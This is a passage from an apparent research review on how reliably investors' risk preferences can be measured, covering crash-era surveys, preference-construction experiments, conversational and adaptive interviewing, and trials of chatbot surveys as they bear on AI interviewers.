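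Beliefs are harder to rule out. The average return that clients expected from stocks over the next year fell from 7.3% to 4.5%, but those whose expectations fell furthest did not become noticeably more cautious. The measure of expectations was poor, though. Some clients said that €10,000 in stocks would be worth at most nothing a year later, and 27% of those who had stated their expectations in 2007 refused to do so in 2009. The clients who refused became more cautious than others on the question about risk and return, but not on the lottery. One would expect this if answers to the risk-and-return question partly reflect uncertainty about the market.

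People also became more cautious about the lottery, where everyone knew the odds, so Guiso and colleagues suggest that fear contributed. Their horror film raised the premium by about half as much as the crisis did, so fear could be strong enough to produce a large part of the change, though this doesn't show that it did.

Clients' trades tended to fit their new answers. After the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, clients who had become more cautious on the four-option question sold, on balance, risky investments worth 5.2% of their assets per month, compared with 2.1% for the rest. The gap may be due to chance (p = 0.09), and the difference between the two groups was even weaker for the lottery question. By Merton's formula, investors with unchanged preferences and beliefs should have been buying. If half of someone's savings is in stocks and prices fall by 40%, stocks make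 up only 37.5% of what is left, and she needs to buy more to return to half.

The retest correlation does little to reveal a shift that most clients share. An adviser who followed the June answers would have told many clients to sell after the fall, when Italian stocks had already been recovering since February 2009.

Other surveys from the same crash produced different results from the Italian one. In the American panel that Bakshi and colleagues analysed, the average answer barely changed. Differences in ownership of risky investments are unlikely to explain this. The Italians were bank clients who mostly owned such investments, while the American survey covered households of all kinds, but Italian clients who had lost nothing became just as cautious. The answer options may matter. The Italian option paired safety with a low return, which may have looked like a good deal in 2009, whereas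 the American option was to be unwilling to take any risk at all.

Guiso and colleagues also discuss a British survey by Weber, Weber and Nosić, who asked customers of an online broker between September 2008 and June 2009 how they would divide £100,000 between British stocks and a safe investment. The customers put less of the money in stocks in March than in September, but their stated attitudes to risk did not change. This could mean that only their beliefs had shifted. Guiso and colleagues point out that the crisis had already begun by September, so the customers may have become more cautious before the first survey.

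### A chart of falling prices

Cohn and colleagues tried to isolate the psychological effect of a crash by prompting some participants to think about one. At a financial trade fair, 162 professionals, many of them advisers, saw an invented chart of either a rising or a collapsing market and answered five questions about how they would invest in it. Each then received 200 Swiss francs and decided how much to put into a risky asset that was equally likely to return two and a half times the stake or nothing. One in five played for real money.

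Professionals who had seen the rising chart invested 57.7% on average, and those who had seen the collapse invested 45.2%. The gap was similar in a second version of the task that hid the odds, at 50.3% against 41.9%. The charts did not measurably change the professionals' guesses about the hidden odds, so beliefs are unlikely to explain the difference. Those who saw the collapse also reported more fear. Frequent traders reacted at least as strongly as the others.

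The sample was small for such a conclusion. After adjusting for age, sex and trading experience, seeing the chart of the collapse lowered investment by 12 percentage points when the odds were known, but the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 21 points.

The result has not held up in other groups. Koenig-Kersting and Trautmann, in *Countercyclical risk aversion*, repeated the experiment with students and found no effect on their investments or emotions. Alempaki and colleagues then used nearly the same charts and questions with 294 online workers, enough to detect an effect of the original size 95% of the time, and found none. They suspected that the charts hadn't frightened anyone, so they ran three more experiments with stronger or more familiar material. Risk taking stayed the same even where the material changed people's emotions. The workers played for a few dollars at most, although other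 experiments have shifted risk taking with stakes this low.

Alempaki and colleagues suggest that the original result may have been a false positive, that the true effect may be much smaller, or that a reminder of a crash may affect only people who invest for a living. *From gloom to doom* (2019) found that such effects also depend on the kind of financial decision. Most clients of an AI adviser are not finance professionals, and there is little evidence that a passing mention of a crash in the conversation would change their answers, though living through a real one may well do so.

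### Fear that passes and caution that lasts

If a crash frightens a client into answering more cautiously, the change could be measurement error or a real shift in her preferences, depending largely on how long it lasts. For someone saving for retirement, a change that fades within a month is error. If she is still more cautious five years later, her preference has changed, even if fear was the original cause.

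We can't tell from the Italian study which happened, because the euro crisis soon frightened the same people again. Some effects may last for decades. In research by Malmendier and Nagel, which Cohn and colleagues cite, people who experienced poor stock returns early in life were still less willing to take risks decades later. They also expected lower returns, so their beliefs had changed along with their preferences.

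The 2009 survey in Italy asked clients directly whether they had changed, and 53% said that the crash had made them more cautious in their investments. But these reports correlated only weakly with the changes in their answers to the question about risk and return (0.12) and to the lottery question (0.07). Noise must explain part of the mismatch, because the two risk questions also agreed poorly with each other in 2007, before the crash, with a correlation of 0.12.

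## What theories of preference predict about asking in conversation

The Italian clients' accounts of whether the crash had changed them barely matched the changes in their answers. Each client may have had a definite preference and reported it badly both times. Or many of them may have had no particular view on an even chance of €10,000 until someone phoned and asked. A good conversation should get closer to a preference the client already has, but if there is none, it would help create the preference it was supposed to measure.

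### Preferences that people discover

The simplest account is that the investor's willingness to take risks existed before anyone asked about it, like her body temperature. Her answers in March and September are two imperfect measurements of it. Asking more questions should average out the error, and asking clearer ones should reduce it. Two conversations should also give similar results even if the interviewer picks different questions, as long as the questions are fair.

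In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), the economist Charles Plott argued that people make mistakes when a choice is new to them, but that incentives and experience lead them to stable preferences they already had. Tufano (2008), in *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, quotes Plott as counting risk aversion among the things people discover through "a process of reflection and practice". An interviewer can prompt some reflection in twenty minutes, but practice is harder to provide because people learn how they bear losses mainly by experiencing them.

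The evidence for preference discovery is mixed. Ferreira and Gravel, in *Revealing preference discovery*, cite several experiments in which people's choices became more consistent as they gained experience. But Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, recalls that in tests he ran with colleagues, violations of the standard theory often persisted even after people had faced the same paid tasks repeatedly.

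Answers can also become stable without people having discovered their preferences. Tufano paid 200 students to drink vinegar mixed with a soft drink. He randomly assigned them to 32 small markets, where each student stated how much money they would want for drinking 60 ml. The middle bid in each market set the price, and the markets ran for six rounds. If the students had been discovering their own distaste for vinegar, the average bids should have stayed about equal across markets. Instead, bids converged within each market while the averages of different markets moved further apart. Differences between markets explained 17% of the variation in bids in the first round and 57% in the last. Someone who had watched only one market could easily have mistaken the convergence for discovery.

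### Preferences that the question helps to form

Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, argues that people often work out a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever the question brings to mind. Much of his evidence comes from preference reversals, in which people choose one option but put a higher price on the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, tested this on the floor of a Las Vegas casino with pairs of bets such as this one, where a chip was worth 25 cents:

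| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Likely win | 11/12 to win 12 chips | 1/12 to lose 24 chips |
| Big win | 2/12 to win 79 chips | 10/12 to lose 5 chips |

Gamblers were offered two bets, one more likely to win and the other with a bigger prize. Both were worth nine chips on average. The gamblers first chose the bet they would rather play, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the likelier win asked a higher price for the bet with the bigger prize.

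Slovic's explanation for preference reversals is that naming a price in dollars draws attention to the dollar amounts, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. When researchers replaced the cash prizes with prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Plott and David Grether designed an experiment to make reversals disappear, but the reversals persisted. Later experiments did eliminate them, in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People in those markets may have been discovering their preferences or learning to avoid the penalties.

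A preference reversal is a consistent pattern, not random error. In an interview transcribed by Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student chose a near-certain win of 400 points over an 11/36 chance of 1,600 all three times he was asked. Yet he priced the near-certain bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. A retest of his choices alone, or of his prices alone, would have found him fairly consistent.

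If preferences are constructed, a second conversation should produce the same results as the first when it asks the same kinds of question, but may not when it asks different kinds. A fixed questionnaire would be more reliable simply because it repeats the same questions, which wouldn't make it more accurate. A conversation that includes several kinds of question can at least show where a person's answers conflict.

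The student did not resolve the conflict between his answers, even after Lichtenstein showed him how she could exploit them. She sold him the long shot for 550 points, swapped it for the bet he preferred and bought that bet back for 401, which left her 149 points ahead. He saw the point, but he felt that cutting his price for the long shot to 399 "wouldn't be right", and he was sure that he would not be happier playing it. He said he might change something but didn't settle on what.

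### First answers that stick

A third possibility is that a person's first answer is partly arbitrary and that later answers stay consistent with it. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed six products to 55 business students. The students turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price and said whether they would buy each product at that price. Then they stated the most they would pay, knowing they might have to buy one. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. A meaningless number influenced how much they offered overall, though their prices still made sense relative to one another.

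In another of their experiments, 44 students heard three unpleasant sounds. After each one, they said whether they would listen again for a suggested sum and then named the smallest payment they would accept. The suggested sums were 10, 50 and then 90 cents for half of the students, and the reverse for the rest. After the third sound, when everyone had seen the same three sums, the students who had started with 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average, while those who had started with 90 asked for 63. The first sum had affected their answers more than the most recent one, even though it came with a different sound.

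Suppose an AI interviewer opens the March conversation by mentioning that many people of the investor's age hold 80% of their savings in stocks. The investor gives a risk-tolerant answer, then repeats it in September because she remembers it. The retest correlation would be high, even though she may have had no preference to measure before the first conversation. If she has forgotten that conversation by September, her second answer could depend on what the interviewer opens with that time.

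It isn't clear how far these results carry over to risk tolerance. The experiments with sounds lasted about 25 minutes, so they can't show whether an arbitrary answer would last six months. Anchors also don't always work. Tufano suggested different prices to his students before the first round and found no significant effect. He suspects this was because they answered a list of yes-or-no questions instead of naming a price. Anchors also seem to affect people's comparisons less than the numbers they give. When Ariely and colleagues' students ranked a sound against other annoyances, such as missing a bus, the anchor made no difference.

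The accounts may each be right about different people. *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) describes a common middle position, that people construct preferences when they are new to a field. On this view, a first-time investor would be much easier to influence than someone who has held stocks through two crashes.

### What people draw on when they rate themselves

In *How people know their risk preference*, Arslan, Brümmer and colleagues (2020) asked 3,493 people in Germany to rate their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, then asked what they had been thinking of when they answered. Most had thought of their own experiences and behaviour, while a minority had compared themselves with others. Among those who named identifiable risks, 53% clearly described risks they had taken and 2% risks they had avoided. People mentioned investments most often, closely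 followed by relationships, and rarely mentioned gambling, the usual laboratory model of risk.

Nine readers then guessed people's ratings from these notes, three per note. Their average guess correlated at 0.27 with the actual rating, which is respectable for notes with a median length of ten words. But people wrote the notes after giving their ratings, so they may have picked memories that justified the rating.

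Taken at face value, the study supports the idea that people have preferences to discover. A person's past decisions are the same in March and September, even if she recalls different ones each time. An interviewer who asks her for more of them should average out some of that variation. But an interviewer who asks only about the time she lost money is selecting which decisions she considers.

Follow-up questions may help readers guess people's ratings. One of the two groups in the study also said whether their risks had been worth taking, and readers guessed that group's ratings better (0.33 against 0.21). The groups differed in other ways, including how much they wrote, so the extra question may not explain the difference in accuracy.

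The study also points to problems with scoring open conversations. Cautious people wrote less, perhaps because risks they avoided are harder to remember than risks they took. Readers also wrongly assumed that vague writers were cautious. Arslan and colleagues suggest that a broad question can sometimes be more valid than a precise one, because it lets people draw on whatever in their lives is most telling. An interviewer who makes every term precise could lose that advantage.

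### A small model of what a conversation does

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. It describes the answer that a person gives in conversation as

y = t + a·e + b

Here t is the stable part of the answer she would give without any influence from the AI agent, and e is the momentary error she would bring to a fixed questionnaire. The dialogue multiplies that error by a, and b is the agent's push. A clarifying question that catches a misread word brings a below 1. An agent that agrees with whatever mood she is in raises it above 1. If b is the same for everyone,

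reliability = var(t) / (var(t) + a² × var(e))

Suppose var(t) and var(e) are both 0.5. If a = 1, the conversation is as reliable as the questionnaire, with a reliability of 0.50, close to that of the American and Berlin retests. Reliability rises to 0.80 if the conversation halves the error (a = 0.5) and falls to 0.31 if it increases the error by half (a = 1.5).

A push that is the same for everyone, like a market crash that lowers every rating equally, changes neither the variances nor the covariance, so b does not appear in the formula. If the agent makes everyone sound more cautious by one standard deviation, every answer is wrong by about two points on a 0–10 scale, but the retest correlation stays the same. Correlations with later behaviour would not reveal the push either. Researchers can detect it only by comparing these people's average answer with that of others randomly assigned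 to a different agent or a fixed questionnaire.

A push that differs between people does more damage. In the table, such a push has a variance of 0.25 and is unrelated to t and e.

| What the conversation does | Retest correlation | Share of variation due to t |
|---|---|---|
| No effect on error, no push | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Same push for everyone | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Push differs between people and repeats each time | 0.60 | 0.40 |
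| Push varies at random each time | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Halves the error, but push differs between people and repeats | 0.86 | 0.57 |

The last row is the most worrying for anyone evaluating a chatbot. Halving the error would by itself give a retest correlation of 0.80, all of it due to t. The repeated push raises the correlation to 0.86, which looks like a further improvement, but the share due to t falls to 0.57.

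### Deliberation or steering

One can reasonably object to treating b as an error, because that assumes the answer given without the agent is the right standard. The investor might tick "not willing" in haste, then talk it over with the agent and realise that she won't need the money for 25 years and could live with some bad years before then. The agent has changed her answer, but the new one seems better than the first.

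Slovic is sympathetic to this view. He cites a proposal that people who design surveys about environmental values should work like architects, helping respondents build an answer they can defend, rather than like archaeologists digging up one that already exists. He also discusses the philosopher MacLean, who argued that doctors inevitably help form their patients' preferences. MacLean wanted them to do it consciously and without dominating the patient, but offered no simple rules for this.

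People sometimes welcome preferences they didn't start with. In *DimSteer*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) gave 16 people an AI writing tool with sliders for changing a draft's style. The participants found the suggested changes useful, yet 15 of the 16 disagreed that they would have thought to ask for them. But a writer can see immediately whether a warmer email is better, whereas an investor who talks herself into holding more stocks may not find out for years how she reacts to a crash.

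The objection is right that influence alone doesn't make an answer worse. But some changes that look like improvements in a person's preferences are improvements in their beliefs. If the investor accepts more stocks because she has learned how long she can leave her money invested, her willingness to take a given risk may not have changed. An interviewer should record beliefs and preferences separately, or the next adviser will misread the score.

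For the rest, we need a way to tell deliberation from steering. In emails that Sugden published, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed letting people decide for themselves which of their conflicting answers they feel represents them better, and in what circumstances they would rather have answered. He gave the example of asking people whether they would buy a theatre ticket after losing either a ticket or the same amount in cash. In informal trials, people who considered the lost cash first said they would buy a ticket, and then said the same about the lost ticket. People who considered the lost ticket first often said they would not buy another, but then said they would buy one after losing the cash. If people had only wanted to be consistent, they would have repeated their first answer in both orders, so they seem to have found the question about cash a better guide. The disease problem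 described earlier left people dumbfounded, and neither answer felt truer to them.

Sugden doubts that people have such stable views about which answer is really theirs. This is a serious problem for an AI interviewer, because a client who has just had a pleasant chat with it will probably agree that the chat's conclusion suits her. It would be better to ask her a week later, without the interviewer, and show her both answers and the interviewer's arguments. If she had weighed those arguments for herself, seeing them again should not change her mind.

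Researchers can also vary the starting point by randomly assigning clients to hear either the case for caution or the case for risk first, with everyone hearing both in the end. If the clients are deliberating, the order shouldn't matter much. If their answers still depend on which case came first, as answers about the unpleasant sounds depended on the opening, the conversation has steered them. Agreement between the groups would be encouraging but not conclusive, because both versions of the agent might lean the same way.

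Some clients, like the student with his two bets, will not settle on an answer even after a fair conversation. Lichtenstein told the student that she was pushing him, and she accepted his contradictory answers when he would not resolve them. An AI built to produce one risk score could have proposed 399 points and moved on. An adviser would learn more about such a client from a record of both answers than from a single number.

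## Experiments with flexible human interviewers and self-adjusting questionnaires

Long before chatbots existed, survey researchers were arguing about how much an interviewer should say. *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey* (Conrad and Schober, 2000) illustrates the dispute with an American employment survey that asks people whether they had more than one job last week. A respondent says they babysit for different people and asks whether that is one job or several. Under strictly standardized interviewing, the interviewer may not tell them, but can repeat the question or use a neutral phrase such as "Whatever it means to you". Under conversational interviewing, the interviewer explains that the survey counts babysitting for several families as one job.

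Supporters of standardized interviewing argue that identical wording prevents the problems that explanations can cause. An interviewer who uses her own words may explain a question badly or hint at an answer, and respondents who ask for help end up answering a different question from those who don't. Critics reply that identical words can mean different things to different people. *The Benefits of Conversational Interviewing Are Independent of Who Asks the Questions* (Hubbard, Conrad and Antoun, 2020) cites Suchman and Jordan's argument that fixed wording may produce answers that are reliable but not valid. For example, a babysitter who counts each family as a separate job, when the survey does not, will probably make the same mistake next month.

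Conversational interviewing in this sense is narrower than conversational elicitation, because the interviewers read every question as written and add only explanations.

### Is a lamp furniture?

Conrad's *Conversational Interviewing* summarises a laboratory experiment that he and Schober ran in 1997. Professional telephone interviewers asked questions from three large government surveys. The respondents answered from fictional material, such as receipts and floor plans, so every question had a known right answer.

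Conrad and Schober's *Conversational Interviewing and Data Quality* discusses a question about household furniture purchases in the past year. One receipt was for an end table, which is plainly furniture, and an otherwise identical receipt was for a floor lamp. The survey's official definition of furniture excludes lamps, so the right answer for the lamp was no, but the question didn't include that definition. A conversational interviewer could briefly explain it, while a standardized interviewer had to let the respondent decide whether a lamp counted.

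When the case was clear, as with the end table, nearly everyone answered correctly under either method. When it was unclear, 28% of answers were correct in standardized interviews and 87% in conversational ones. Guessing would do better than 28% on a yes-or-no question, so many people were probably confident in a wrong reading of the question. The conversational interviews took more than three times as long.

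A later experiment added three sets of rules that gave interviewers some freedom. Conrad and Schober, in *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys*, report the accuracy for unclear cases under all five:

| When interviewers could explain | In whose words | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 28% |
| Only on request | Official definition | 59% |
| Only on request | Interviewer's own | 55% |
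| On request or unprompted | Official definition | 66% |
| On request or unprompted | Interviewer's own | 87% |

Unprompted help mattered because respondents often didn't ask for it. Even under the most flexible rules, they asked for an explanation in only 47% of the unclear cases. In a computer version, respondents could click on a term to see its definition. They did so in 83% of unclear cases when told they would need definitions to answer correctly, but in only 23% when told only that definitions were available.

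### A national sample interviewed twice

In the laboratory, the researchers made half of the cases unclear on purpose, so the results don't show how often people's real circumstances fit a question badly. For their 2000 study, Conrad and Schober had 227 Americans answer the same ten factual questions about their own homes and purchases in two telephone interviews about a week apart. The first interview was standardized for everyone. The second was standardized for 118 people, chosen at random, and conversational for the other 109.

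Respondents changed 11% of their answers when the second interview was standardized and 22% when it was conversational. Conrad and Schober concluded that the conversational interviewers were correcting misunderstandings from the first week, although in an ordinary retest more changes would suggest a less reliable method. One respondent had said that five people lived in her home, including a sister at college. She changed her answer to four when the second interviewer explained that the survey leaves out people who are away at college.

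The purchases people listed support this interpretation. In the first interview, 57% of these purchases fitted the official definitions. In the second, the share was still 57% in the standardized group but 95% in the conversational group. If the explanations had merely unsettled people, their new answers should not have fitted the definitions so much better.

When respondents misread a question the same way each time, the retest correlation is inflated, just as it would be if an AI agent repeatedly pushed them toward the same answer. Correcting these misreadings can therefore make a better measure look less reliable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that true scores, lasting misreadings and momentary errors are unrelated and have variances of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The retest correlation is 0.70, although true scores account for only half of the variance. If an interviewer corrects every misreading,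 the retest correlation falls to 0.5 / 0.8, or about 0.63, while true scores' share of the variance rises from 0.50 to about 0.63.

Clarification was also inefficient. The median conversational interview took nine minutes, compared with five for the standardized one. In a sample of transcripts, respondents asked for help on only 4% of questions, and interviewers often recited definitions before the respondent had said anything. About three quarters of the interviewers' interventions changed no answers.

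Rewording the questions would not easily solve the problem. Respondents misunderstood 23 of the 26 parts of the official furniture definition, and a question that covered them all would be very long.

### Do flexible interviewers add their own error?

Defenders of standardized interviewing expect flexible interviewers to differ more in the answers they obtain. Researchers measure this with the intra-interviewer correlation, which is the share of the variation in answers that comes from which interviewer a person happened to get. Even a small value matters because each interviewer talks to many people. If each one interviews m people and the correlation is ρ, the variance of the survey's average grows by a factor of

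1 + (m − 1)ρ

If each interviewer conducts 30 interviews, and answers collected by the same interviewer have a correlation of 0.02, the variance of the survey's estimates is 1.58 times as large as it would be without interviewer effects. A survey of 1,000 people is then only as precise as one of about 630 without those effects.

West, Conrad and colleagues (2018), in *Can conversational interviewing improve survey response quality without increasing interviewer effects?*, tested this in a national face-to-face survey. Conversational interviewing improved the answers and seldom did much to raise the correlation among answers collected by the same interviewer. Where the correlation rose slightly, the reduction in bias outweighed the loss of precision. Conrad and Schober had found no interviewer effects in 2000, but they had only five interviewers for each method in the second week.

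These results are reassuring about trained human interviewers who explain definitions someone else has written, but they are less informative about an AI interviewer. If one AI model interviews everyone, there are no differences between interviewers to measure, and a bias that affects all its interviews would not show up in this statistic.

### Opinions, which have no right answer

In 2000 Conrad and Schober warned against applying their results to opinions, because interviewers might not be able to explain opinion questions without influencing the answers. Nobody can look up how much risk an investor is willing to take, the way they could look up a government agency's decision on whether a lamp is furniture.

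Hubbard and colleagues tested conversational interviewing on opinion questions in June 2011, as part of the University of Michigan's monthly telephone survey of consumers. After an interview of about half an hour, 490 people answered ten of the questions again in the same call. The second round was conversational for 258 of them, chosen at random, and standardized for the other 232. Five of the questions were factual, such as how many working mobile phones the household had. The other five asked for opinions, such as whether the country would have good or bad times financially over the next year, and how risky it is to drive while drowsy.

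Even in the standardized group, people changed 19.7% of their opinion answers, compared with 6.8% of their factual ones. They had heard the same words less than an hour earlier, so few can have had a real reason to change their minds. The changes were mostly noise, which can occur even without a long gap between interviews.

People in the conversational group changed 27.8% of their opinion answers and 9.0% of their factual ones, so explanations added about eight percentage points for opinions and two for facts. Relative to the changes people made without explanations, the two effects did not differ significantly. Hubbard and colleagues conclude that clarification improves people's understanding of both types of question.

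For opinions, this conclusion assumes that extra changes mean better understanding. Conrad and Schober could check answers against lists of purchases, but Hubbard and colleagues had no such check for opinions. An interviewer who nudged everyone towards pessimism about the economy would also have produced extra changes, and so would have scored well on this measure.

The timing of the definitions offers some evidence that they did more than push people to change their answers. Some interviewers often gave definitions immediately after reading the question. Their respondents changed 24% of their answers after these early definitions, and 35% after definitions given in response to a request or a sign of confusion. If the definitions had only pushed people, the timing should have mattered less. But people who hesitate may also be less sure of their first answer and more likely to change it anyway.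 Conrad's overview includes a 2012 study in which hesitant answers were less reliable than fluent ones.

Most of the extra changes came from explanations of the answer options. When interviewers could define the options, people changed 40% of their answers, compared with 23% in standardized interviews. When the definitions covered terms in the question, the figures were 20% and 17%, a difference that could be due to chance. Hubbard and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to pick a different label than to rethink an opinion.

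Such a change can happen even when the respondent's view stays the same. For the question about drowsy driving, interviewers could explain that "extremely risky" meant that driving while drowsy "will cause an accident every time you do it". Hardly anyone should choose the top option under that definition, so someone who had chosen it would have to move down. The pattern held when Hubbard and colleagues left this question out, but any definition of an answer option could have the same effect.

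A definition of "average risk" would help the investor with her four statements if she heard it every time. If an AI explained the term in September but not in March, her answer could change for that reason alone. A fixed questionnaire could avoid this by printing the definition for everyone.

A definition can also replace a person's own judgement. Hubbard and colleagues defined "better off financially" as having more money left over at the end of each month than a year ago. A woman who has taken on a bigger mortgage to buy a home she loves may have less left over and still feel better off. The definition makes people's answers easier to compare, but the answers no longer describe quite what each person means by "better off". An AI that defined risk tolerance as, for example, the largest loss a client could watch without selling would similarly be deciding for the client what the term means.

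Interviewers also differed in how well they judged when to help. Sixteen took a test that asked them to identify emotional situations from recordings of speech with the words made unintelligible. High scorers gave a definition before the respondent could speak on 1% of questions, compared with 16% for low scorers. The high scorers' respondents changed about as many answers as the low scorers' respondents, and their conversational rounds were half a minute shorter. A typed chat lacks the pauses and "um"s that these interviewers listened for, but software can respond to delays. In one of Conrad and Schober's laboratory studies, the computer offered a definition when a respondent had been inactive for too long.

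Neither Hubbard and colleagues nor Conrad and Schober gave the same people two conversational interviews, so their experiments can't show whether answers are more stable when an interviewer explains the questions each time.

### Choosing the next question by a statistical rule

A questionnaire can also adapt without explaining anything, by using earlier answers to choose the next question. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2018) developed such a method, dynamically optimized sequential experimentation (DOSE), in *Loss Attitudes in the U.S. Population*. People repeatedly choose between a sure amount and a lottery, and a program estimates how averse they are to risk and to losses.

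For gains, the program assumes that a person values x dollars at x^ρ, where a ρ below 1 means that they are cautious. It also assumes that people make mistakes, and that they make fewer when one option is much better than the other:

probability of choosing the better option = 1 / (1 + exp(−μ × difference in value))

A higher μ means more consistent choices. The program starts with a range of possible values for each of these numbers and gives every combination a probability.

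To see how it learns, suppose there are only two kinds of people, neutral (ρ = 1) and cautious (ρ = 0.5), that both are equally common, and that μ is 2. The program offers a choice between $4 for sure and an even chance of $10 or nothing. A neutral person values the lottery at 5 and the sure amount at 4, so she takes the $4 only by mistake, about 12% of the time. A cautious person values the lottery at 1.58 and the sure amount at 2, and takes the $4 about 70% of the time. If the respondent takes it, Bayes' rule gives the probability that she is cautious:

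0.70 / (0.70 + 0.12) = 0.85

Before each question, the program does this calculation for every question it could ask and both possible answers. It picks the question whose answer should, on average, reveal the most about the person. Offering $1 instead of $4 would be less informative, because both kinds of people would usually prefer the lottery. After the person answers, the program updates the probabilities and picks the next question in the same way.

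The remaining 15% chance that the respondent is neutral allows for a mistaken answer. Simpler adaptive methods rule out part of the range after each answer, so they can't reach the correct estimate after one early mistake. With DOSE, later answers can still correct the estimate.

To isolate the benefit of choosing questions well, Chapman and colleagues used data from 120 people who had each made 140 such choices in earlier laboratory experiments. They compared estimates from questions in the order DOSE would have picked with those from questions in random order. After 20 questions, the DOSE estimates were on average 12% away from those based on all 140 choices, while the random-order estimates were 21% to 22% away. It took about 50 random questions to match 20 chosen ones. The people and their answers were the same, and nobody explained anything, so the whole gain came from the choice of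 questions.

If a similar gain applied to an ordinary questionnaire, ten well-chosen questions would be as informative as about 25 others. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a reliability of 0.60 would rise to 0.79, though the increase would be smaller if errors made on the same day are correlated.

### Retests of adaptive questionnaires

Chapman and colleagues also used DOSE in a representative survey of 2,000 Americans in 2015, and 1,465 of them answered again about six months later. The DOSE estimates of risk aversion were more stable than those from price lists, in which people compare one lottery with a series of sure amounts. Price-list estimates were least stable for people who chose inconsistently, while DOSE estimates were equally stable for everyone. A later paper, *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters*, reports that DOSE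 was also quicker to complete.

Because DOSE was less noisy, its estimates of risk aversion also correlated more strongly with cognitive ability (−0.21) than the price lists' estimates did (−0.04). Among people who chose consistently, the price lists showed a correlation similar to DOSE's.

Ahn, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting*, applied the same idea to patience. Delay discounting is how much less people value money when they have to wait for it. In the formula they used, a person values an amount A after a delay D at

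V = A / (1 + kD)

where a higher k means less patience. If k is 0.1 per month, $800 in ten months is worth $400 today.

Fifty-eight students chose between hypothetical amounts now and $800 later. They came in twice, about a month apart, and on each visit completed two sessions with a Bayesian method like DOSE and two with a staircase method. The staircase also adapts, but by a simple rule. It starts with a choice between $400 now and $800 later, then raises or lowers the immediate amount in steps that halve each time. Agreement between sessions, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was as follows:

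| Sessions compared | Bayesian method | Staircase |
|---|---|---|
| Same day, first visit | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Same day, second visit | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| A month apart | About 0.8 | Below 0.8 |

On the first visit, the Bayesian method reached a reliability of 0.9 within seven choices, while the staircase had not reached it after 42. But the same-day figures probably overstate the method's reliability. The program often ended up asking nearly the same questions in both sessions, so students may have remembered their answers. Ahn and colleagues also excluded people whose choices were highly inconsistent, including 71 of 808 participants in a larger online test.

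Agreement was much lower over a month, as it was across weeks for Wölbert and Riedl's lotteries. Ahn and colleagues cite a fixed 27-question questionnaire whose retest correlations among college students were between 0.7 and 0.8 after five weeks and after more than a year. The Bayesian method reached about 0.8 in ten choices, so it was considerably quicker but not clearly more stable.

These methods also need a mathematical model of the preference, and they can't detect that someone has misread a question. If an investor thinks that an even chance of $10 or nothing means she might lose $10 of her own, DOSE will record her as cautious. A human interviewer or an AI might notice and correct the misunderstanding. But if a chatbot that asks follow-up questions proves more reliable than a fixed form, the improvement may come from its choice of questions. A self-adjusting questionnaire can also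 choose questions based on the client's earlier answers, without the risk of flattering her.

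## Trials in which a chatbot or AI interviewer asks the questions

The simplest survey chatbots send scripted questions as chat messages and can vary them even less than a self-adjusting questionnaire can. Most trials of these chatbots predate today's language models, but the trials show how a chat window affects people's answers when the questions stay the same.

### The same questions in a chat window

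Celino and Re Calegari (2020), in *Submitting surveys via a conversational interface*, tested a chat tool that contained no AI. In October 2019 they asked 300 online survey workers what motivated them to do such work. A hundred filled in a web form, a hundred answered the same items in a chat window, and a hundred answered an informally reworded version in the chat window, with buttons, stars and sliders. Cronbach's alpha, which reflects how consistent answers are within one sitting, was 0.83 for the form, 0.84 for the chat with the same wording and 0.89 for the reworded chat. These differences could be due to chance.

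Celino and Re Calegari conclude that a chat is at least as reliable as a form. The alphas support this for a single sitting. They also cite the finding that respondents agreed with one another to a similar degree in all three versions. This matters less for measuring preferences, because a questionnaire that drew the same answer from everyone would produce perfect agreement without distinguishing cautious investors from bold ones.

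Celino and Re Calegari also measured how varied each person's answers were, since people who aren't paying attention often click the same option repeatedly. Answers varied least in the chat with the original wording and most in the informal rewrite. They attribute the low variation to the chat's scrolling, which always put the answer options at the bottom of the screen, so people could keep clicking without moving the mouse.

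The chatbot did less well in a study by Zarouali, Araujo and colleagues, *Comparing chatbots and online surveys for (longitudinal) data collection*. In late 2020 they asked 304 Dutch panel members about the day's news every day for two weeks. About half answered a scripted chatbot on Skype, and the rest used a web form. On the first day, the chatbot users took longer and wrote shorter answers to open questions. Alpha for a scale of psychological reactance (resistance to being told what to do) was 0.80 with the chatbot and 0.88 with the form, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

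The form's higher alpha may partly reflect careless answering. The form showed the scale as a grid, while the chatbot asked one item at a time. When people tick the same column all the way down a grid, their answers look consistent, which raises alpha. An attention check told people to select "strongly disagree", and 50% of the form users did so, compared with 62% of the chatbot users.

Users in different studies disagreed about which method was more pleasant. Of 200 people who took another of Celino and Re Calegari's surveys as both a chat and a form, 81% preferred the chat, but it had only 7 questions and the form had 21. In Zarouali and colleagues' study, chatbot users found their surveys less enjoyable and less useful than form users did. The chatbot users had to type every answer, and any novelty had probably worn off after two weeks.

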